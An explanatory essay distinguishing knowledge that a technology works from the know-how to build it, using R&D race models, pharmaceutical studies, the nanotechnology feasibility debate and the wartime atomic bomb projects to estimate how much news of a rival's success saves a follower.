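# Know-how versus know-what: how much a follower gains from knowing that a technology is possible

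## What is the difference between knowing what works and knowing how to make it?

On 6 August 1945 the United States announced that it had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. A physicist in Moscow or Paris who heard the news now knew that such a bomb was possible, but not how to build one.

The physicist had gained *know-what*, or knowledge of what works. This includes knowing that a result is achievable and, more specifically, which approach achieves it. *Know-how* is the ability to produce the result, including the designs, procedures, tools, materials and practised skill. A team that invents something by itself gains both at about the same time. But a team watching another from outside, as governments have watched each other's weapons programmes, can gain know-what without know-how. AI developers are now in a similar position, since a company that releases a model shows its rivals what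 the model can do but may keep the training method secret.

The first project to achieve a result is the *leader*, and any other project pursuing that result is a *follower*. The least a follower can learn is *existence knowledge*, the fact that someone has succeeded. *Route knowledge* is more detailed know-what about which candidate approaches succeeded or failed. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a glassblower's sense of when the glass is ready.

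Two measures of delay are easy to run together. The *lag* is the calendar time between the leader's success and the follower's, and anyone with the two dates can work it out. *Time saved* is how much later the follower would have succeeded without a given piece of knowledge. Write T(K) for the date on which a follower holding the knowledge K succeeds. The time saved by one item k is then

T(K without k) − T(K)

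The date T(K) is on record once the follower has succeeded, but the date it would have succeeded without the news has to be estimated. Suppose the leader succeeds in year 0 and the follower in year 4, and the best estimate is that the follower would have needed until year 7 without the news. The lag is four years, and the news saved an estimated three. Another follower with the same four-year lag might have saved no time if it was already committed to the right approach when the news came.

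The time saved by having both kinds of knowledge is not simply the sum of what each saves alone. Suppose a follower hears of the success and also steals the drawings. It might have finished on nearly the same date without the news, since the drawings alone could have persuaded it that the technology was possible. It might have needed years more without the drawings, and might never have started without either. Anyone who claims that one kind of knowledge saved a certain number of years therefore has to state what else the follower knew.

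### Drexler on knowledge and know-how

The American engineer Eric Drexler distinguished knowledge from know-how while writing about the limits of technology. A proof that some machine is impossible, for example, is new knowledge, but it doesn't enable anyone to build anything new. People who confuse science with technology, Drexler wrote, "imagine that new knowledge always means new know-how", and some even suppose that knowing everything would let them do anything.

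That remark concerns science and technology in general. Drexler's account of engineering helps apply it to a race between two projects. He describes scientists as aiming for a single theory that exactly fits every case, and engineers as aiming for at least one design that meets or exceeds a set of requirements. Having more possibilities therefore leaves scientists more uncertain but gives engineers more freedom.

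A working machine proves that at least one design meets the requirements, but an outsider who sees only that the machine works does not learn which design it uses. If many designs would meet the requirements, the outsider can find one without knowing the leader's, so the leader's secrets matter less than they would if only one design worked.

### What a follower may learn, rung by rung

Know-what and know-how both come in degrees. The table sets them out as a ladder, with a fission bomb as the example.

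| What the follower learns | In the case of a bomb | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| That someone did it (existence knowledge) | One bomb destroyed a city | Which approach worked, and whether that approach is within its own means |
| Which approach did it (route knowledge) | The leader made plutonium in a reactor and compressed it with ordinary explosives | Quantities, shapes and dimensions |
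| The design (know-how) | Drawings of the weapon and its parts | How to make parts that match the drawings |
| The procedures (know-how) | Written steps for refining, casting and testing | Whatever the authors left out, and how to tell a good batch from a bad one |
| The skill (know-how) | People who have done the work, or practice that makes up for their absence | How to handle problems that are peculiar to its own plant |

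A follower who hears that a technology works learns a little more than that it is possible. The news usually comes with a date and the name of the organisation behind it, so the follower also learns that the tools available that year were enough for an organisation of roughly that size, but not whether the leader was lucky.

Route knowledge also includes knowing which approaches failed, though this part is less visible. A follower can use a list of failed approaches even if nobody has succeeded yet, because it doesn't need to fund teams to try them again.

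Turning a design into a procedure for making it can be trivial or very difficult, depending on the technology. Drexler, for example, proposes atomically precise manufacturing, which would use arrays of nanoscale devices to guide reactive molecules into position and so build large objects with atomic precision. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes of an interview by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records his description of a gradient from "soft" to "hard" nanotechnology. Soft systems are made of biological or similar molecules that assemble themselves in solution. They are difficult to design but relatively simple to make, because chemists already know how to synthesise large molecules that fold and join up. Hard systems would be stiff structures of materials such as diamond. Drexler holds that these are simple to design but not yet possible to make.

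A leaked design would help a rival much more with a soft device than with a diamond gearbox. The difficult part of making a soft device is finding a sequence that works, so a rival who obtained one could probably make the device. Drawings of a diamond gearbox would leave the rival in the same position as Drexler, with a plausible design and no means of producing it.

Followers can acquire the levels of knowledge about a technology out of order. A hired engineer may bring skill but no drawings, and a specimen bought on the open market may reveal much of the design but little of the procedure. These levels cover only what a follower can learn. Know-how also includes tools and materials, which a follower has to buy or build, so complete instructions for a reactor are of little use to a country with no uranium.

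### Ryle's distinction and Nelson's

"Know-how" is easily confused with the term "knowing how", which the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated from "knowing that" in the 1940s. He argued that acting intelligently cannot mean consulting a rule and then applying it, because consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. Doing it well would then require consulting another rule, and so on without end. He concluded that knowing how to play chess is not a matter of knowing a set of truths about chess. Philosophers still dispute this. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it.

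Ryle's distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how differs from the one between know-what and know-how. All know-what is knowing-that, since it consists of facts about what has worked, but so is much know-how. A drawing, a melting point and a list of suppliers are all facts that someone can write down and a spy can steal. On the ladder, Ryle's distinction falls between the written procedures and the skill. A reader who took know-how in Ryle's sense would wrongly conclude that a follower can't get any of it from documents.

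The economist Richard Nelson offers a definition of know-how that is more relevant to rivals. In *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, he defines it as the body of knowledge that, at a given time, shapes and supports the practices of people skilled in a field. Some of it is explicit, like an engineering design, and some exists only in particular people's skills. Nelson also includes any understanding of why a practice works, and the ability to find and coordinate the many specialists a job requires.

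On this view, know-how is spread across a field in different places and forms, and a follower starts with the share its own industry already has. How much it gains from a piece of news therefore depends on that share. The news that a bomb is possible can be very useful to a country with chemical plants, instrument makers and trained physicists, and almost useless to a country without them.

Nelson draws one boundary differently, by including in know-how the experience that a practice works, even when nobody can explain it. This resembles know-what but differs in who holds it. A metalworker who knows from experience that her own recipe works can already pour the alloy, which an outsider can't do just from hearing that it works.

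He also asks why know-how has grown quickly in information technology and against infectious diseases, but slowly in house building and against many cancers. He suggests that some fields have had more and better resources, while others are harder because the underlying science is weak or the necessary components do not exist yet. He leaves open whether some problems are difficult by nature.

### A technology that nobody has demonstrated

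Drexler and one of his critics differ over much the same two explanations. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people, including Drexler, about atomically precise manufacturing for a short investigation of its risks, and found no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible even in principle. In *Nanosystems*, his technical book on the subject, Drexler proposed machinery that would position molecules to about a tenth of a nanometre and assemble a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. After a request from Congress, the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the proposal in four pages of a longer report and reached no verdict. Its committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because it thought nobody could yet predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems would reach. It recommended funding experimental demonstrations.

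Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy gives that judgement less weight because the Society's few pages on the topic seem to be about an older, looser idea, in which tiny mobile assemblers build almost anything atom by atom.

Drexler thinks progress has been slow because people disagree about both whether the technology is feasible and how to get there. In his view, then, the field lacks existence knowledge and route knowledge. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is inherently difficult, so the field lacks know-how. He grants that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting funded.

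Drexler has roughly estimated how much agreement would help. In the 2015 interview, he did not expect factories of this kind within ten years, but thought them possible in that time with a well-organised and properly focused effort. The ten years ended in January 2025 without a nanofactory, as he expected, but his claim about a focused effort remains untested. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, so he also thinks resources matter.

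One good argument for Jones's side comes from a point he makes for another purpose. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agrees that machines can work at the level of single molecules, because living cells are full of them. Cells build new molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy. He credits Drexler with pointing this out in 1986. So researchers have had one sort of existence proof for decades, but it has not enabled them to build a molecular factory.

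A cell seems to be the wrong existence proof, because it is soft and wet, while the doubts concern stiff machinery that works dry. In general, knowing that something is possible means knowing that a particular result is achievable, and a follower may be pursuing a different one. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, an essay for the effective altruism community, makes the same distinction between a "core" form of atomically precise manufacturing, which is known to be feasible, and the far more capable forms that would matter to the world, which remain in doubt.

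Drexler and Jones agree more about the route than their dispute suggests. Both think the soft path is more promising than the main alternative, moving atoms one at a time with a scanning probe microscope. Drexler would begin with a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in solution and moves in steps of about a nanometre. It would build more capable devices, and those would build better ones, until the process led to dry factories that handle hard materials. Jones doubts the last stage, the move from soft materials to hard ones.

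The difficulty of moving from solution to a dry factory is hard to dismiss. In solution, random thermal motion carries molecules to where they are needed and turns them through every orientation along the way, but a dry factory has to move and orient them with machinery. Drexler suggests introducing mechanical transport while the system is still in solution, then reducing the solvent as convenient. According to the interview notes, he has not written extensively about this transition.

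Suppose a laboratory unveiled a dry nanofactory and let visitors watch it turn simple chemicals into flawless diamond parts. Doubt about feasibility would end. The quantities that the Academy's committee thought unpredictable would each have at least one measured value. Funders who had stayed away because they feared the technology was impossible would no longer have that reason. If the laboratory also disclosed that it had followed the soft path, that would largely settle the argument about pathways.

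The visitors would go home without the machines used to build the factory. On Drexler's route each generation of devices builds the next, so a rival would have to produce its own printer, then its own intermediate devices, and then solve the problem of the missing solvent. An answer in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) describes this dependence: "If we were better at making things, we could make those machines". Seeing the finished factory might show a rival how hard it had been for someone else to build, but it would make the job easier only by sparing the rival some wrong turns. A demonstration would therefore remove the obstacle that Drexler describes but leave most of the one that Jones describes.

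Drexler's more recent writing gives Jones some support. In his January 2025 essay *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler writes that the difficulty of designing protein molecules had long held back work on intricate, atomically precise devices, and that AI methods have recently bypassed older design methods. That difficulty was a shortage of know-how, which a consensus on feasibility would not have fixed directly. A consensus might have fixed it indirectly by drawing more people and money into protein design earlier, so the admission does not refute Drexler's view.

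Open Philanthropy, after hearing both men, remained highly uncertain how much of the delay came from doubts that someone could resolve. Better evidence would come only after a demonstration. If well-equipped laboratories that had stayed out of the field then matched the result within a few years, doubt had probably been holding them back. If they spent freely and still took decades, the delay came from the difficulty of the science.

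## How can the news of someone else's success save a follower time?

A follower that hears of a success still has to decide to compete, find an approach that works and build the thing. Let D be the delay before it commits serious money and people, S the time it spends searching for a working approach, and B the time it spends building. Counted in years from the leader's success, the follower then takes

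T = D + S + B

This T is the lag. The sum is a simplification because real projects overlap the stages, for example by ordering equipment before the last test is finished.

Existence knowledge mainly reduces D, because doubt about feasibility is a common reason for holding back. Route knowledge reduces S, because a follower that knows which approach worked can ignore the others. Know-how reduces B. This match is rough, since a stolen drawing, for instance, shows the route as well as the design.

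News of a success changes what the follower believes but leaves the problem just as hard. It saves time only if the follower then acts differently, such as by starting earlier or dropping a hopeless approach.

### Deciding to start

A firm is considering a project that costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. The firm puts the chance of success at 10%, so it expects a return of 0.1 × 50 = $5 million, half the cost, and turns the project down. Then a rival succeeds. The firm now thinks success almost certain, expects a return of nearly $50 million, and funds the project. If it would otherwise have waited three years for better evidence, the news has cut D by three years.

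The break-even chance is 10/50, or 20%, so news shortens the delay only if it raises the firm's estimate from below 20% to above it. A firm that already put the chance at 30% would have gone ahead without the news. A firm that started at 1% and suspected the rival of exaggerating might raise its estimate to 15% and still refuse. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, starts from the same rule for drug companies, except that a project has to beat the firm's best alternative use of the money.

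The size of the prize can change too. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a race between firms that do not know how hard their project is. When one firm passes an intermediate stage, the other is further behind and less likely to win. But it also learns that the stage can be passed, and expects to need less time than it had thought. Either effect can be larger. If coming second cut the prize in the example from $50 million to $8 million, the firm should refuse even if it is certain to succeed.

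A rival's weapon may instead make having one more valuable. Suppose a government still thinks its project has only a 10% chance of success, but now values the weapon at 150 instead of 50 because its enemy has one. The project's expected value rises from 5 to 15, so the government funds it at a cost of 10, though it is no more confident of success than before. A rush of funding after a rival's success is therefore weak evidence that learning the weapon was possible caused the funding.

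A lack of news from rivals also affects the decision. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) analyses a race in which firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, cut their spending and may leave. Good news at that point could save a project that was about to close. Firms can also learn from whether a rival stays in the race. In *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2003), each of two firms has private information about feasibility and can see whether the other is still competing. A firm that sees its rival quit has reason to suspect that the rival's information was discouraging.

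Drug companies seem to act readily on weak signals from rivals. Panos Markou, Stylianos Kavadias and Nektarios Oraiopoulos studied 9,041 projects at the 15 largest pharmaceutical companies between 1999 and 2016. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), firms were more likely to take a drug into trials when rivals had early-stage projects, but the drugs chosen this way were no more likely to win approval. The odds of approval improved only when a rival's drug for the same condition had succeeded in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Success in a related condition made no difference. The improved odds do not prove that the follower learned anything useful, since both firms' drugs may have done well because the condition was easier to treat.

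A cautious follower may also hear of one success and still wait to see it repeated. Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms choosing whether to adopt a digital technology with ten times the average return of the old way of working. The technology barely spread when firms copied whatever was common among their neighbours, but adoption could take off quickly when they looked only at neighbours who were outperforming them. With about four neighbours each, a single successful example could be enough to convert a firm. When firms had more neighbours, which is more realistic, they needed many examples.

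### Searching for an approach

Now suppose the follower has committed itself and has five candidate approaches. Each takes a year to test, the follower can afford one test at a time, and exactly one approach works. The right one is equally likely to come up first, second, third, fourth or fifth, so on average the search takes

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 years

A follower that knows one of the five must work can skip the last test. After four failures the remaining approach has to be the right one, and building can begin. The average becomes

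(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.8 years

The news has saved the follower about ten weeks. Even that saving depends on the leader's approach being on the follower's list, which a public demonstration cannot guarantee.

If the follower hears which approach worked, it tests only that one, and S falls to 1 year. It spends that year checking the approach because the report may be mistaken or deliberately false. A follower that trusted the report completely could start building at once.

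The table adds four years of building. It also assumes that a follower with no news would have waited three years before committing.

| What the follower knows | D | S | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the leader | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| One of the five approaches works | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Which approach works | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Which approach works, plus drawings that halve the building time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

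Existence knowledge saves 3.2 years here, and all but ten weeks of that comes from D. A follower that had already committed itself would need 7 years without the news, and the news would save it only those ten weeks. Route knowledge would save this committed follower two of its seven years, or three if it also skipped the check. It would still face four years of building, which know-what cannot shorten. The longer the building takes, the smaller the share of the total time that route knowledge can save. With 20 years of building, it could save a committed follower at most 3 years out of 23.

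An experiment with AI compared a general direction with a more worked-out method. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6-Terra on 40 tasks in which a prover has to convince a checker that a statement is true. "Student" prompts offered only a general direction, such as looking for an invariant, a property that stays the same when the object is rearranged. "Expert" prompts also specified which local structure to recover and what to compute from it. The model passed 9 tasks at baseline and 22 with the expert's help. The researchers also observed that a model that had learned the general algorithm for a family of tasks still struggled to carry it out as a complete proof. These results suggest that much of the help came from the detail, but they give no figure for S or B, because the experiment measured tasks passed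 rather than time and the expert's advice mixed route knowledge with know-how.

### Saving money instead of time

A follower with enough money can fund five teams to test its five approaches at once and finish the search in a year. Knowing in advance which approach works would not make the search any faster, but the follower would pay for one test instead of five.

The United States searched in this way during the Second World War. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that American officials at first backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, and they carried four through to production. A perfect tip might have saved them some of this money, but it would not have pointed to a single method, because the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from two of the methods used in combination.

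Richard Nelson worked out an example with a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. Scherer adds the option of testing prototypes one after another, stopping at the first good one. If the first two are poor, the third is completed whatever its quality.

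| How the developer searches | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 months | $90 million |
| Two prototypes at once | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| Up to three prototypes in turn | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |

If the developer receives a reliable tip about which design is good, it builds that prototype and completes it in 40 months for $60 million. The tip saves 18 months if the developer would otherwise have built one prototype, 10.8 months if it would have built two at once, and 25.7 months if it would have tested them in turn. Working out how much time the same tip saved therefore requires knowing how the developer would have searched without it.

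According to Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, building rival prototypes looks most attractive when the advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer finds that the best number of parallel approaches rises with the value of the result and falls with each approach's chance of success. Knowing which route works will therefore tend to save money for a rich government in a hurry, which would otherwise try several routes at once, and years for a small laboratory, which would have to try them one by one.

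### Carrying on after failures

The three-year average for an uninformed search assumes that the follower never gives up. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its five approaches works and a 50% chance that none does. After one failure, its confidence that any of them works drops to 44%, and after four failures to 17%. If finishing would still cost 10 for a prize of 50, the follower needs a 20% chance of success to break even, so it should now stop, with one approach untested. If one of the five does work, there is a one-in-five chance that it is the untested one.

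A follower that knows one of the five approaches works becomes more confident in the remaining ones after each failure, while an uninformed follower becomes less confident. After four failures, the informed follower is certain that the fifth approach will work. If the uninformed follower would have quit, the time saved has no finite value, because there is no finishing date to compare against. A fair estimate therefore has to report how the news changed the chance of finishing as well as how many years it saved.

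People work longer on a problem when they think it has a solution. Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, gave volunteers puzzles about measuring out water with jars, and told them beforehand how likely each puzzle was to be solvable. The volunteers spent longer on a puzzle when they had been told the chance was higher. All the puzzles were unsolvable, so the experiments could not test whether the extra time helps people find solutions.

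AI models may also respond to encouragement. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its users told it not to give up. We can't tell from one success whether the model would have found the proof without that instruction.

### Copying the wrong thing

A rumour about the leader's method may be false. In the example with five approaches, a follower misled by a false rumour loses a year testing the wrong approach, then needs 2.5 years on average to search the other four. The total is 3.5 years, compared with 3 if it had ignored the rumour and 1 if the rumour had been true. On average, following the rumour saves time if it is more than 20% likely to be right, which is the chance that a random guess would be right.

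This holds only if the follower gives up on the wrong approach after a year. If it trusts the rumour enough to persist for three years, the search takes 5.5 years, and the rumour has to be right more than 56% of the time to be worth hearing. People are prone to this mistake. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues gave 3,632 people 100 presses each on buttons that paid out at unknown rates. Players could swap a button for a new one but could never go back. Most played close to the optimal strategy, but they stayed with poor buttons too long.

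Followers can also misread a real success, because they usually see a rival's results but not its methods. *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (Wolitzky, 2018) gives the example of maize farmers in western Kenya. A full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant gives the biggest harvest, but half a teaspoon gives the most profit, and switching to it would raise farmers' net income by about a quarter. A farmer who sees a good harvest next door cannot tell whether half a teaspoon is effective or the neighbour used a whole one. In Wolitzky's model, people who observe enough results make the right choice about innovations that can improve the visible result, but not about innovations that only save costs.

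Observers can easily tell from an atomic explosion that a new method works, because no older method could have produced it. They learn much less when a firm finds a cheaper way to make an ordinary product, because the product would look the same if the firm had used the old method.

Followers have more trouble working out what a rival tried when the rival has good private information. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of a drug company's chief executive who can see how well a competitor's drug performs but not the research strategy behind it. If both companies relied on the same public data, the executive could guess what the competitor had tried and learn from the result. But a competitor with accurate private data might have tried something else. In the paper's model, which has only two possible actions, this uncertainty can stop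 people from learning the truth however many results they see.

A follower that can observe the leader's choices may still not know which ones mattered. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *From Individual to Social Imitation*, simulated organisations whose choices depend on one another, so that a practice which helps one can harm another. Organisations that checked whether a practice suited them before adopting it did better than those that copied blindly, and the advantage grew as the choices became more interdependent. Most of the gain came from comparing a few candidates. Working out which practices mattered also required observing the organisations that failed. Even if every successful laboratory bought the same furnace, the furnace may be irrelevant, because the unsuccessful ones may have bought it too.

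Correct advice can also do harm. *MathAdv* (2026) gave AI models hints in ordinary language about how to prove theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The hints helped two general-purpose models from DeepSeek but substantially reduced the scores of two models trained specially for formal proof. The researchers suggest that informal advice interfered with the patterns the specialised models had learned. Human specialists may react differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that route knowledge is equally useful to every follower.

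### Learning from a rival's failure

In the search example, news of a failure also saves time. If a follower learns that one of its five approaches has failed elsewhere, it has only four left to test, and its average search falls from 3 years to 2.5. This half-year saving is more than the fifth of a year it saved by knowing that one of the five must work.

Krieger used data on drug projects from 1997 to 2014 to measure how firms react to news of a competitor's failure. He compared phase II projects whose firms had just received such news with projects whose firms had not. When the competitor had used the same technology against the same disease, firms became more than twice as likely to end their own project. When it had used the same technology against a different disease, the rate at which firms ended projects rose by 18%. A failure with a different technology had no effect on average,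 even though it removed a competitor from the market.

Krieger roughly estimates that phase II trials would have run 3.7% longer in total if firms had not learned from one another's failures, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of investment. He took several steps to rule out the possibility that similar drugs were failing independently at about the same time. However, the figures measure how quickly firms stopped projects, some of which might have worked.

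Firms have good reason to hide their failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. A firm that finds the risky line to be a dead end switches in secret and leaves its rival to waste time there. This secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a line that would have worked, because it has found nothing, has seen no patent from its rival, and suspects that the rival has found a dead end. Only the less productive firm quits early in this way.

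*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a different motive for silence. A player that has had no success may hide this so that the other player keeps experimenting, hoping to learn from the results. Whatever the motive, silence can lead a follower to misjudge its position. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that a company may fall behind without noticing, or continue a doomed project after its competitor has quietly left.

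A leader's failure may also reflect the tools or resources it had at the time. Scherer notes that the centrifuge was among the most promising ways to enrich uranium in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the Americans cancelled its production plant in November 1942. It later became the preferred method of low-income countries. A follower that had permanently ruled out the centrifuge would have avoided testing it but missed a cheap way to enrich uranium.

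### Measuring the time saved

Suppose a follower succeeds four years after the leader. At least four things besides the news of the leader's success could have shortened the lag.

A follower may finish sooner for reasons other than knowing that the technology is possible. Espionage is the most obvious, since stolen drawings can make the news redundant. Greater effort is harder to account for. A follower that tests five approaches at once instead of one at a time can cut its search from three years to one without learning anything about which approach works. Existence knowledge explains the time saved if the follower spent more because it now believed in the project, but not if it spent more out of fear of its rival. Budgets alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the historian needs records of what the decision-makers thought their chances were.

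Published science can bring two projects to the same point even if neither hears of the other. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many problems, and many of the strategies for attacking them, are public knowledge, so when a problem is "in the air" its solutions are too. Better tools have a similar effect. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Hall describes a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system who used the same AI model, in different ways, on the same problem. When two groups have the same new tool, the tool alone, rather than news of each other's work, could explain why one finishes only days or weeks after the other.

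Firms also usually choose when to release the news. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) considers a two-stage race between firms that are unsure whether the project is feasible. A firm announces that it has completed the first stage if it does so early, but not if it does so late. Early successes may be more common on easy projects, where followers would have been quick anyway. Comparing races with and without announcements would then exaggerate the announcements' effect.

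A good natural experiment would need news that surprised followers and reached some of them later than others for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as censorship or delayed publication. Krieger's study uses a similar kind of surprise, since drug firms could not easily predict when a competitor's trial would fail. The news would also have to convey only one kind of knowledge. A 2007 US law is a partial example. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), drug firms could see little more than whether a rival had started or stopped a trial before the law, and could see detailed results after it. The example is only partial because the law also changed what each firm had to reveal about itself, and a firm that expects to see its rivals' results may choose to wait for them.

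Recordings of the German physicists held at Farm Hall in 1945 show what they believed when they heard about the atomic bomb. When AI companies release models but withhold the methods, outsiders can measure how long it takes rivals to match them knowing little more than that it can be done. Neither case includes a comparable group that never heard the news.

To show how the news saved time, records would need to give separate dates for when each follower committed itself, settled on an approach and finished building, and they would have to include the followers that gave up. For example, ten of twenty similar laboratories might hear of a success a year before the others, with no details of the method. If those ten start about a year earlier but take just as long to search and build, the news shortened D, the delay before starting. If all twenty start together but the informed ten abandon fewer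 projects, the news helped by making them persist. If the ten also choose the leader's approach more often than the rest, they learned more than the bare fact of success, either from the news itself or from someone who passed on details.

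## Did believing a bomb was feasible change what wartime projects did?

Until the Americans tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, no government knew that one would work. Each had to rely on its scientists' estimates, so the wartime projects show how much believing that a bomb was feasible could affect a project before anyone knew that it was. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) calls the period something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers it compares (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) worked on the problem.

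### Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD report

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Germany in December 1938. Physicists soon saw that each split might release enough neutrons to split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether this could make a practical weapon depended mainly on the critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that keeps a chain reaction going, and on the cost of each kilogram of that material. The obvious material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very laborious to separate from the rest. Multiplying the critical mass by the cost per kilogram gave the cost of a bomb, and early guesses at both varied enormously.

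In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, or 13 tons in a more favourable arrangement. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, put it at "a pound or two". They sent the government a secret memorandum, and Britain set up the MAUD Committee to investigate.

Their estimate was far too low. Jeremy Bernstein, in The New York Review of Books in 1992, gives it as 600 grams and the correct value for pure uranium-235 as 58 kilograms. He thinks this error led first the British and then the Americans to believe a bomb was feasible, and that nobody would have tried to build one if the estimate had been in tons. An equally large error in the other direction would have given more than five tons.

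The MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready in about two years. It estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, and that running them cost about 70 times as much per bomb as the committee had expected. The bomb took four years. The committee was right that a bomb was feasible, but it greatly underestimated the cost and time required.

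### How the Americans came to commit themselves

The United States had set up a uranium committee in October 1939, but Ord describes it as badly run and short of money. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He described the results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

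James Conant, who oversaw much of US war research, had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him in September 1941 saying that he now had before him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon". He said that if anyone was going to make it, the United States had to make it first, and that this required an all-out effort. His reversal is useful evidence because we know both his earlier position and his reason for changing it.

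According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Vannevar Bush, the president's chief science adviser, described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research, but to come back before starting production. On 6 November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Bush sent the committee's findings to Roosevelt on 27 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later, and Roosevelt gave his approval on 19 January 1942.

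The US government fully committed in September 1942, when it gave the project top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. By Ord's figures, it spent about $15 million in the three years before that and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

The MAUD Committee's advice about how to build a bomb was much less useful than its confidence that one was feasible. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, the committee recommended separating uranium by gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method. The Americans pursued all three. Plutonium fuelled the Nagasaki bomb, and the electromagnetic plant produced the project's first highly enriched uranium. The British did pass on one important technical fact, that a uranium bomb had to use fast neutrons. Ord finds that the Americans had not considered this in two years of work.

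Fear and war may also have contributed to the American decision. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the American programme in 1939, but the programme still languished for two years, so fear alone was not enough. Pearl Harbor came too late to explain what Conant said in September or what Roosevelt authorised in October, though it may well explain why the government was willing to spend so much in 1942. The evidence is consistent with fear giving the Americans a reason to want the bomb and the British report persuading them that it was attainable.

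The time the report saved is harder to estimate. The United States took about six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, and more than half of that passed before it made a major commitment. If it had committed when Frisch and Peierls made their estimate, and had then taken the same three years to build a bomb, it would have had one in early 1943. That is too optimistic, because the later work relied on research done in the meantime. But the delay was long enough for a change of belief to matter, and it would have lasted longer if the report had stayed in Briggs's files.

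### Why Germany did not attempt an industrial effort

Germany began early, with a secret meeting of officials on fission in April 1939. The army set up a research project that grew to about 100 scientists. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most prominent theorist, wrote a two-part report on fission in the winter of 1939–40.

According to project members Erich Bagge and Kurt Diebner, as retold in *Getting even with Heisenberg* (Landsman, 2002), the German army asked in December 1941 for something of immediate military use within nine months. The physicists replied that this was impossible, and the army handed the project to a civilian research council.

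The officials did hear that a bomb was possible in principle. In a talk on 26 February 1942, published as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, Heisenberg told them that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor would produce another explosive element, now called plutonium, which would be easier to separate. According to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with their existing resources. The government dropped the idea of a bomb but let research on a reactor continue.

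The German army's report of early 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material. Compton's committee had given almost the same range three months earlier, but the two governments reached opposite decisions. Landsman thinks the German figure probably refers to plutonium, so the comparison is inexact. But plutonium's critical mass is about a third of uranium-235's, so anyone who believed the figure had no reason to think a uranium bomb would need tons.

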